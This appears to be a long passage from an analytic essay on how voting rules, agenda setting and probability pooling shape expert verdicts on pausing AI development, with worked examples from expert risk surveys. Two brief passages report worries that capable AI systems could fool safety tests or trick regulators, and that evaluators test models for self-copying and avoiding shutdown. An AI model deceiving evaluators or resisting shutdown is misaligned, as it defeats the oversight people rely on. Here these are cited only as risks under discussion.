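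This approval result is fragile, because each of the three middle options can win without anyone changing their first choice. If the 27 researchers who prefer the current speed had "somewhat slower" as their second choice, "somewhat slower" would win with 62 approvals. If those 27 kept their original rankings but the 30 who chose "somewhat slower" had "current speed" second, "current speed" would win with 80. If everyone approved of only their favourite, approval voting would amount to plurality voting, and "somewhat slower" would win with 30.

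Under the Borda count, no option can score more than "current speed" if the rankings are single-peaked and the first choices are those of the survey. "Somewhat faster" can at most tie with it, and "somewhat slower" always scores at least one point less. Rankings that are not single-peaked could change this result. But someone who trusts the single-peaked assumption has two rules that agree on the current speed, and need not worry much about which one to use.

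May's conditions can't be used to choose between approval voting and plurality. Goodin and List show that if voters use approval ballots, a similar argument picks out approval voting, provided that the anonymity condition is made slightly stricter. They defend plurality only for ballots that record one choice per person, and they don't argue for using such ballots.

### Splitting and merging options

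Whoever writes the list of options can also change the winner. Suppose Grace and colleagues had added "slightly slower", and 4 of the 30 researchers who chose "somewhat slower" had switched to it, but no one else had. "Somewhat slower" would have fallen to 26, and "current speed" would have won the plurality with 27. Social choice theorists call this vote splitting. Similar options divide their supporters, and a rival wins without becoming more popular.

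Merging options has the opposite effect. If the survey had combined its two faster options into one, "faster" would have won the plurality with 39. If it had combined only the two slower ones, "slower" would have won with 35. So plurality could favor slowing down, continuing or speeding up, depending on how finely the survey divides each end of the scale.

The median doesn't have this weakness. However many options the survey offers for slower progress, 35 researchers still want slower progress and 39 want faster, so the median researcher, number 51, remains at "current speed". Dividing "current speed" into finer options would only locate the median more exactly.

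These calculations assume that researchers would keep the same underlying preference and choose the option nearest to it. But a new option may change how people understand the old ones. Goodin and List point out that when each person casts a single vote, we can only guess how people would vote if options were added or removed.

### Respondents were not casting votes

The respondents were saying what would make them optimistic, not choosing a policy, and nobody told them that their answers would go through a voting rule. If they had known that the most popular answer would take effect, some of those who chose "much slower" might have switched to "somewhat slower", which had a better chance of winning. The 30% share for "somewhat slower" is therefore not a prediction of how a ballot would turn out.

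An answer about optimism also doesn't show how strongly a person feels. One researcher who chose "somewhat slower" may be nearly as hopeful at the current speed, while another may regard the current speed as reckless. If they ranked the options in the same order, every rule used here except approval voting would treat them alike. Approval voting would distinguish them only if they approved different options.

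The answers may be predictions rather than preferences. A researcher who would be most optimistic with slower progress may expect it to turn out better for humanity, and could be mistaken. May's conditions mainly concern fairness to voters and options, so a count that meets them all can still be wrong about which speed would turn out best.

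## Cycles, agenda control and strategic answers

The median was stable for pace because speeds have a natural order from slow to fast. Pause policies are harder to order, since some people see a halfway policy as a compromise and others see it as a trap. If enough people see it as a trap, majority votes can cycle, with every policy losing to some other policy.

### A circle of majorities

Suppose 99 experts are choosing among three policies. "Continue" means no new restrictions. "Conditional pause" means governments agree now on what would trigger an international halt, and companies stop only if the trigger occurs. "Pause now" means an immediate halt. The experts form three groups of 33.

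| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | continue | conditional pause | pause now |
| Planners | conditional pause | pause now | continue |
| Pausers | pause now | continue | conditional pause |

In a direct vote, "continue" beats "conditional pause" by 66 to 33, with the support of the optimists and pausers. "Conditional pause" beats "pause now" by the same margin, with the support of the optimists and planners. But "pause now" also beats "continue" by 66 to 33, with the support of the planners and pausers. Each policy loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each expert's ranking is consistent, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

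The pausers may rank a conditional pause below no pause, even though it seems closer to what they want, because they think a half-measure gives false assurance. They might fear that politicians would consider the danger dealt with, while the pause would depend on tests that a capable AI system might learn to fool. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate on pausing, mentions the worry that AI systems could trick regulators into thinking they are safe. The essay *We're not ready* warns that a partial pause might collapse and lead to much faster progress than if nobody had paused.

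But probably few supporters of a pause rank half-measures last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, but calls Amodei's November plan a step in the right direction even though it falls well short of that. If all the pausers preferred a conditional pause to continuing, the conditional pause would beat both other policies by 66 to 33. The cycle remains only if at least 17 of the 33 pausers rank the conditional pause below "continue".

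Looking at people's last choices is a simple check for this danger. With three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, preferences are single-peaked exactly when at least one option is nobody's last choice. In the example, each policy is the last choice of 33 people, so preferences are not single-peaked. Surveys usually ask respondents which option they like best, but asking which they like least would show how far the group's preferences are from single-peaked.

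### Setting the order of votes

Now suppose a chair holds two votes, the first between two of the policies and the second between the winner and the remaining policy.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue or conditional pause | continue | continue or pause now | pause now |
| conditional pause or pause now | conditional pause | conditional pause or continue | continue |
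| pause now or continue | pause now | pause now or conditional pause | conditional pause |

The policy that the chair holds back until the second vote always wins. So a chair who knows the rankings can choose the outcome even when every ballot is counted correctly.

The experts could defend themselves by looking ahead. In the first row, the optimists can see that if "continue" wins the first vote, it will then lose to "pause now", their last choice. If they vote for the conditional pause instead, it wins the first vote and then beats "pause now". But when everyone looks ahead, the second row leads to "pause now" and the third to "continue". Each order still produces a different verdict, so the chair can still determine the verdict by choosing the order.

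Letting the experts choose the order themselves doesn't help either. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that groups decide democratically on a similar preliminary question, how much weight each group's preferences should get. But if the experts know which policy each order leads to, they will rank the orders just as they rank the policies, and the same cycle will return.

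An open letter also sets an agenda, because it compares only one proposal with the default of continuing. If each of the 99 experts signs any letter whose proposal they prefer to continuing, a letter for pausing now gets 66 signatures and a letter for a conditional pause gets 33. One newspaper could then truthfully report that two-thirds of experts want an immediate pause, and another that two-thirds reject even a conditional one.

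Signatories don't all compare the same options. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the lab employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), although he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He was comparing a planned response with a panicked one, and may well rank both below continuing development without interruption. Astral Codex Ten describes the 2023 pause letter as a compromise that people signed to support various other positions. The organisers of the debate that year could not find anyone to argue for what the letter requested.

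Pause proposals also differ in several ways, such as their length, which systems they cover, who must comply and who checks compliance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when policies vary along several dimensions, majority cycles generally extend to almost all of them, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The theorem requires only that each person's preferences vary smoothly and that no two people have the same preferences, even over a small range of policies.

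The series can even end at a policy that everyone ranks below another available one. A fourth policy added to the example shows how. It is a conditional pause with badly drafted inspection rules, and all 99 experts rank it just below the original version. The chair first puts "conditional pause" against "continue", and "continue" wins. "Pause now" then beats "continue", and the badly drafted version beats "pause now" with the votes of the optimists and planners. Each vote is decided by two to one, but every expert prefers the original conditional pause to the final result.

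A chair's power has limits. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that when voters prefer policies closer to their own favourite, agenda control gets harder as the "yolk" gets smaller. On a map of policies, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' favourite points in half. Such a group is much easier to move towards the centre than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. A chair is therefore unlikely to lead a panel of experts to an absurd policy, but may still have room to choose between a conditional pause and a mild slowdown.

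### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining the rankings of a fixed, finite group of people into a single group ranking has some defect comparable to majority voting's circle. If there are more than two options, no such rule meets all five of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out.

- Unrestricted domain: as in May's theorem, the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, including ones in which the pausers put the conditional pause last.
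- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if all 99 experts prefer a conditional pause to pausing now, the group ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no expert whose preference for one policy over another always becomes the group's preference, whatever the other 98 think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of "pause now" against "continue" depends only on how each expert ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts the conditional pause.

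Majority voting between pairs meets every condition except social ordering. The Borda count always gives a ranking but violates independence. In the example, all three policies tie with 198 points. If the pausers move the conditional pause up from third place to second, it rises to 231 points, while "pause now" stays at 198. The group then prefers a conditional pause to pausing now, although no expert has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

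To see why the conditions clash, call a set of experts decisive if the group must prefer one policy to another whenever everyone in the set does. Weak Pareto makes all 99 experts together decisive. Suppose the optimists and planners together are decisive too. Both prefer a conditional pause to pausing now, so the group must too.

If the ranking puts "continue" above "pause now", the optimists get their way against everyone else, since the planners and the pausers all prefer pausing now. Otherwise, "pause now" ranks at least as high as "continue". The conditional pause ranks above "pause now", so it must also rank above "continue". The planners then get their way, although everyone else prefers continuing to a conditional pause.

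Either way, 33 experts have overruled 66. Independence implies that they will do so whenever the experts split the same way over that pair of policies, regardless of where anyone ranks the third. Unrestricted domain and weak Pareto then let us extend this power to every pair, so those 33 are decisive. We can apply the same reasoning after dividing them into two smaller groups, and keep dividing until the decisive set contains only one person, who is a dictator.

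One way out is to give up unrestricted domain. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, majority voting meets the other four conditions. But the organisers would need to know beforehand that there won't be too many experts like the pausers, and they can't exclude those experts without deciding part of the question themselves.

Another solution is to ask experts for ratings. For example, each expert could grade every policy on a five-step scale from "excellent" to "terrible", and the policy with the highest median grade would win.

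| | Continue | Conditional pause | Pause now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | excellent | acceptable | terrible |
| Planners | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Pausers | poor | terrible | excellent |
| Median | poor | acceptable | poor |

The conditional pause wins. With an odd number of voters, this grading method meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not covered grading, and that grading "changes the nature of voting".

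The drawback is that the grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If the pausers called continuing "good" instead of "poor", its median grade would be "good" and it would win, even though no expert's ranking had changed. That would be the right result if the pausers disliked continuing less than their first grades suggested. If they merely graded more generously, the result would depend on how they used the words. When people may have very different grading standards, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

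A third way out is to accept more ties. Arrow's conditions already allow ties, but they require that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if we drop this requirement for ties and keep everything else, every remaining rule gives power to an oligarchy. The whole group prefers one policy to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any single oligarch can block a preference they disagree with. If all 99 experts are oligarchs, one dissenter can turn a 98-to-1 majority for a pause into a tie. A tie leaves the default in place, so development continues.

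Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets its conditions for every possible set of rankings, but many sets have a clear winner. If 60 of the 99 experts ranked the conditional pause first, it would beat each alternative, whatever the rest of the rankings looked like. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Several researchers have also argued that majority cycles are rare in practice, though this is disputed.

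The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, where simple majority rule meets all five conditions. A poll comparing one well-defined pause with continuing can therefore give a sound majority verdict on that choice, but it can't rule out that a third policy would beat the winner. Theorists have also proved related impossibility results for combining probabilities, and for combining beliefs with values.

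### Can discussion prevent cycles?

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion helps produce the single-peaked preferences that can prevent cycles. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefings, then spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning competing experts. Participants ranked policies on 13 issues, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs, before and after the discussions.

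For each issue, List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were all single-peaked along the same line. In the example with 99 experts, this share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no tied rankings. In the polls, the share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points. It rose from 52% to 80% on the question of how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue.

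On average, the participants' first choices became slightly more divided after the discussions, but they came closer to agreeing on what the disagreement was about, for instance on how to order energy sources from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. The discussions also changed the Condorcet winner on eight of the 13 issues, so deliberation can change which option wins as well as make the result more stable.

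The average rise was 13.4 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but the three prominent ones (the British monarchy, Australia's head of state and New Haven's airport) showed a fall of 0.6 points. On the issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the rise was 14.7 points among participants who knew more by the end of the weekend and 5.2 points among those who knew less. This suggests that learning contributes to the rise, and that people aren't merely copying the rankings of politicians they like.

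Ingham (2013) denies that good theory or solid evidence supports such an effect of deliberation. The evidence is thin in places, since six of the nine polls were about Texas electricity and the finding about prominent issues is based on three cases.

The results only partly carry over to AI experts. Pausing AI is now a prominent issue among them, which suggests a small effect. But even on the three prominent issues, the better-informed participants showed a rise of 8.1 points, and AI researchers may resemble those participants. The researchers may also have thought less about the details of pause policies than about the general idea, in which case discussing those details could help more.

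The 2023 debate on pausing is a discouraging precedent, though it wasn't a Deliberative Poll and nobody measured rankings before and after. The participants could not agree on what they meant by "pause", and Astral Codex Ten reports that most of them posted their manifesto and then left the debate. But one participant, David Manheim, concluded that the great majority of the differences were about predictions rather than values. If so, evidence and discussion might reduce them.

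But discussion could also make a cycle more likely. Suppose all the pausers at first prefer a conditional pause to continuing. If a good speaker then convinces 17 of the 33, and no one else, that half-measures give false assurance, the panel goes from having a clear winner to having none.

### Strategic answers

So far, all the experts except the optimists who looked ahead have reported their true rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a voter can gain by lying under the Borda count. One voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter falsely ranks B last, B falls to 9 points and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had recommended similar methods centuries earlier, wanted voters to swear an oath first.

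Changing the rule can't remove the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to rules that pick exactly one winner for every possible combination of rankings. If at least three options can win and the rule doesn't always pick the same voter's favourite, then in at least one situation a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common, or that voters know enough about one another to exploit them.

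The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed that if preferences are single-peaked, rules based on the median are safe from manipulation. Suppose a panel is choosing how many months a pause should last. If you want 24 months and the median is 12, asking for 60 changes nothing, since you are already above the median. You can move the median only by asking for less than 12, which can only move it further from what you want.

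Moulin's rules also allow "phantom" voters, fixed answers that the organisers add before anyone votes. Organisers can use one to break ties when the number of voters is even, or use several to build in a burden of proof. If a panel of nine experts votes on how long to pause and the organisers add two phantoms at zero months, the median of the 11 answers is above zero only if at least six experts want a pause, which amounts to requiring a two-thirds majority. As List and colleagues note, later work found opportunities for manipulation where preferences are not single-peaked. This limits where Moulin's result applies but doesn't contradict it.

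Experts can also exaggerate risk estimates to move the average. Suppose ten experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and an eleventh believes it is 20%. If everyone is honest, the mean is (10 × 5 + 20) / 11, or about 6.4%. If the eleventh expert reports 100% to pull the mean closer to her own estimate, it rises to (10 × 5 + 100) / 11, or about 13.6%. If a government had promised to pause at an average of 10%, her exaggeration would have triggered the pause. The median is 5% in both cases.

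When most estimates are near the bottom of the scale, people who want a high average have much more room to exaggerate than people who want a low one. If the eleventh expert believed the risk was 1% and reported zero, the mean would fall only from 4.6% to 4.5%.

In a survey with 650 answers, one person who reports 100% instead of 20% raises the mean by only about 0.12 percentage points. Strategic answers are therefore a greater danger in small panels, or when many people exaggerate in the same direction.

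The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far an answer lies from the middle. For the same reason, it would give no extra weight to an expert who had excellent evidence for 100%. It also discourages exaggeration only among people who want the group's estimate to be as close as possible to their own. An expert who believes the risk is low may still want a pause, because even a low risk exceeds her threshold for one, and so she may have a reason to overstate the risk.

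Suppose five experts put the risk at 2%, one at 5% and five at 10%, so the median is 5%. One of those who believe the risk is 2% wants a pause and reports 50% to try to get one. Six of the 11 answers are now 10% or higher, so the median doubles to 10%.

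## Averaging experts' estimates of catastrophe

A group's risk estimate depends on whether one takes the mean or the median of the experts' answers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. A government that had promised to pause AI development at 7% would pause if its advisers used the mean and continue if they used the median. The choice also affects the trend. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9% but the median stayed at 5%, so one journalist could report that researchers had become much less worried and another that their views had not changed.

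### How far apart the estimates are

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues quote the medians: 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The AI experts' median is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%.

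Part of the spread in estimates comes from how the questions were asked. Grace and colleagues set no deadline, which should raise the answers. The assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which Dietterich objected to, should also raise them. People also mean different things by "catastrophe". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

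Experts' estimates can vary greatly with the severity of the catastrophe in question. In mid-2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2% (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

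Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and that on current trends the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing one. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* plots mean probabilities, which a few very worried experts can pull well above the median.

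The researchers warn against adding these risks up because the categories overlap. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same disaster, it would be 10%. The experts' answers don't show where the chance falls between these two figures.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why people disagree so much about the risk from AI. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, later led to an article in *Risk Analysis* (2025). The institute recruited 11 people who thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute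 found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. These questions would usually have an answer by 2030.

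The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said that the arguments had not caused their estimates to change. In percentage points, the concerned group's median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics', but in proportion each moved by a fifth. The choice between differences and ratios matters because it also separates the two main methods of averaging.

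The institute found moderate evidence against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that the two sides had misunderstood each other. Each could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

Events before 2030 also explained little of the disagreement. One of the questions expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

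Four longer-term disagreements mattered more: how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The median forecast for when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

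The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So a sceptic who reported 0.12% could still be worried about AI. Many sceptics thought even their own forecasts of existential catastrophe were worryingly high.

The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the figures of 20% and 0.12% don't show how expert opinion is distributed, although Severin Field's survey of AI experts also found two clusters. The figures are still useful for testing methods of averaging, because both groups had thought hard about their answers.

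### Why argument need not produce agreement

A theorem seems to imply that the two groups should have agreed. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people have the same prior (the probabilities they start from before seeing any evidence) and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be identical. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

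The idea behind the theorem is that an estimate is itself evidence. If someone starts from the same prior as you, reasons perfectly, and gives 20% where you give 1%, they must know something you don't, so you raise your estimate. They learn something about what you know from your new figure and adjust theirs. In the end you can't both know that you disagree.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that Aumann's theorem may not apply to practical disagreements, because people may have different priors and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. In the institute's project, different priors seem the bigger obstacle, since the participants had plenty of time to learn one another's views. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that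 the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The theorem doesn't establish which starting point is right.

The participants also seem to have learned more from some people's opinions than from others'. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

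Small shifts in opinion occur in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* looked at scholars who had worked with an opponent on a disputed question. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. A divided group of AI experts is therefore unlikely to agree on one number through discussion, so anyone who wants one will probably have to calculate it from their separate estimates.

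### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute reports that in May and June 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100.

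The panel also made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress until 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

This is closer than any survey of p(doom) to the information needed to decide whether to pause. But a pause might not lower the risk by eight percentage points. Progress might be slow because powerful AI turns out to be very hard to build, which would reduce the danger regardless of policy. A pause would slow progress in a world where powerful AI may be easy to build, and development might resume afterwards. Still, both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because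 it leaves society less time to adapt, and a pause would provide more time.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that the experts had not given this probability, because the institute had asked them what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best of three descriptions of progress.

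Two experts can forecast the same share of votes for rapid progress while disagreeing about how probable it is. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to report it wrongly if it doesn't. She should forecast 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%, or about 28% of the votes. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance and also expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, but he expects 25% to report it wrongly if it doesn't happen. He should also forecast about 28%.

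Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the design, arguing partly that a forecast about votes lets the institute reward accuracy later. But the institute accepted the criticism of how it had described the result and corrected the text.

Bouchard also complained that even the slowest scenario was extremely ambitious, since it had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. That complaint now looks weaker. By May 2026, a model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

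The dispute doesn't directly concern the forecasts of catastrophe. But combining the 2% and 10% into one figure requires the probabilities of slow and rapid progress, which the vote forecasts don't provide.

The panel's general outlook has changed only gradually. Experts who rated AI's likely importance in 2040 twice, in 2025 and 2026, raised their average rating by 0.2 levels on a ten-level scale. Views on policy may be moving faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

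### Linear and geometric pooling

Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. If expert *i* gives the probability *pᵢ* and has the weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the group's probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary mean.

Geometric pooling works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If *oᵢ* is the odds that expert *i* gives, the group's odds are

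o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ,

and its probability is o / (1 + o).

Suppose two people's estimates have equal weight, and one person holds the concerned group's final estimate of 20% while the other holds the sceptics' 0.12%. Linear pooling gives (20% + 0.12%) / 2, or 10.1%. Geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of their odds, which are 0.25 and about 0.0012. This gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

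With an illustrative pause threshold of 5%, linear pooling favours a pause and geometric pooling favours continuing. Any real threshold depends on values as well as facts. Changing the weights shows how much the two methods differ.

| Weight of the concerned group | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
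| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

Linear pooling crosses the threshold once the concerned group has about 25% of the weight, and geometric pooling only at about 71%. On a panel of 100 equally weighted experts who each hold one of these two estimates, 25 concerned experts could therefore bring about a pause under linear pooling, while 30 sceptics could prevent one under geometric pooling. Choosing an averaging method has an effect like setting the quota for a vote, although it looks like a technical detail.

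### Averaging before or after new evidence

Suppose both experts agree that a worrying discovery is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. After such a discovery, each expert should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten, according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

If a government has already combined the estimates by linear pooling, it starts from 10.1%, or odds of 0.112. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 1.12, a probability of 53%. But if the experts update before the government averages their estimates, the concerned expert goes from 20% to 71% and the sceptic from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the average is 36%. With a threshold of 40%, the government would pause if its staff did the averaging before the news and continue if they did it after.

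With geometric pooling, the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. Pooling first gives odds of 0.0173, which the update raises to 0.173, a probability of about 15%. If the experts update first, their odds are 2.5 and 0.012, and the square root of the product is again 0.173.

Linear pooling gives inconsistent results here because the weights stay equal. The discovery was more probable on the concerned expert's view than on the sceptic's, so it is also evidence that the concerned expert is the better guide. If the government revises the weights from 50–50 to about 73–27 in the concerned expert's favour, the average of the updated estimates becomes 53%, the same as when it pooled first. Linear pooling can therefore handle new evidence consistently, but only if the weights may change, and an official panel that gives each member an equal say will probably not want to reduce some members'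 weights after every discovery.

The advantage of geometric pooling also depends on everyone agreeing how strong the evidence is. In the adversarial collaboration, the questions that mattered most to the two groups were fairly different. The concerned group cared most about alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. When experts would multiply their odds by different amounts in response to the same evidence, there is no agreed group update for the pooled estimate to match.

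### What each method gives up

Two theorems explain why nobody has found a method with all the advantages. Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that meets two conditions: the group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and it is zero if every expert's is zero.

Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under some technical conditions, only geometric pooling gives the same result whether averaging comes before or after updating. His theorem covers methods that calculate a score for each outcome from the experts' probabilities for that outcome, then scale the scores to add up to 100%.

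Geometric pooling therefore has to break one of McConway's conditions, with the awkward result that the pooled chance of extinction can depend on how the other outcomes are divided. Suppose the two experts must divide their probabilities among extinction, a lesser catastrophe and no catastrophe. The concerned expert gives 20%, 60% and 20%, and the sceptic gives 0.12%, 1% and 98.88%. Geometric pooling now puts the chance of extinction at 2.9%, up from 1.7% when the only options were extinction and no extinction. The estimate has risen by more than half, although neither expert has changed their mind about extinction. Linear pooling gives 10.1% both times.

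Geometric pooling is also very sensitive to estimates near zero. If the sceptic lowered their estimate from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the linear pool would stay at about 10%, but the geometric pool would fall from 1.7% to less than 0.2%. Geometric pooling would give sceptics as much room to exaggerate as linear pooling gives worried experts.

A single estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric pool zero, whatever the other estimates are. This would be a problem in large surveys. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 64% of respondents gave non-zero probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the other 36% gave zero to at least one of them. If even one of these people gave zero to extremely bad outcomes, the geometric pool of roughly 2,700 answers is zero.

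An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on which number she chooses. Suppose that 90 experts put the risk at 10% and ten put it at zero. If the analyst replaces the zeros with 0.1%, the geometric pool is 6.5%, which is above the illustrative 5% threshold. If she replaces them with one in a million, the pool is 3.4%, which is below it.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the format of the question. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The respondents were members of the public, and experts may be less easily swayed. When each median is pooled with an estimate of 20%, the change of format lowers the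 linear pool from 12.5% to 10%, and the geometric pool from 10.3% to 0.013%.

### Which average to use

Linear pooling makes the most sense for a decision-maker who thinks that one side is right but doesn't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, the overall risk is 10.1%. A patient whose two doctors disagreed this much about the risk of an operation would be unwise to use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.7%, unless she had good reason to trust the optimistic doctor more.

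The best argument for geometric pooling is that it responds to differences between small probabilities, which barely affect a linear pool. If the sceptics raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, that would be a striking change of mind. The geometric pool would rise from 1.7% to 5.2%, but the linear pool would rise only from 10.1% to 10.6%.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to treat the experts, but not as a good way to find the truth. They favour geometric pooling when the experts have the same information. When each has private information, they recommend multiplying the experts' contributions instead of averaging them.

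Suppose two experts start from a risk of 1%. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by five, so both now say 4.8%. Any average of their estimates is 4.8%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 25 and arrive at about 20%.

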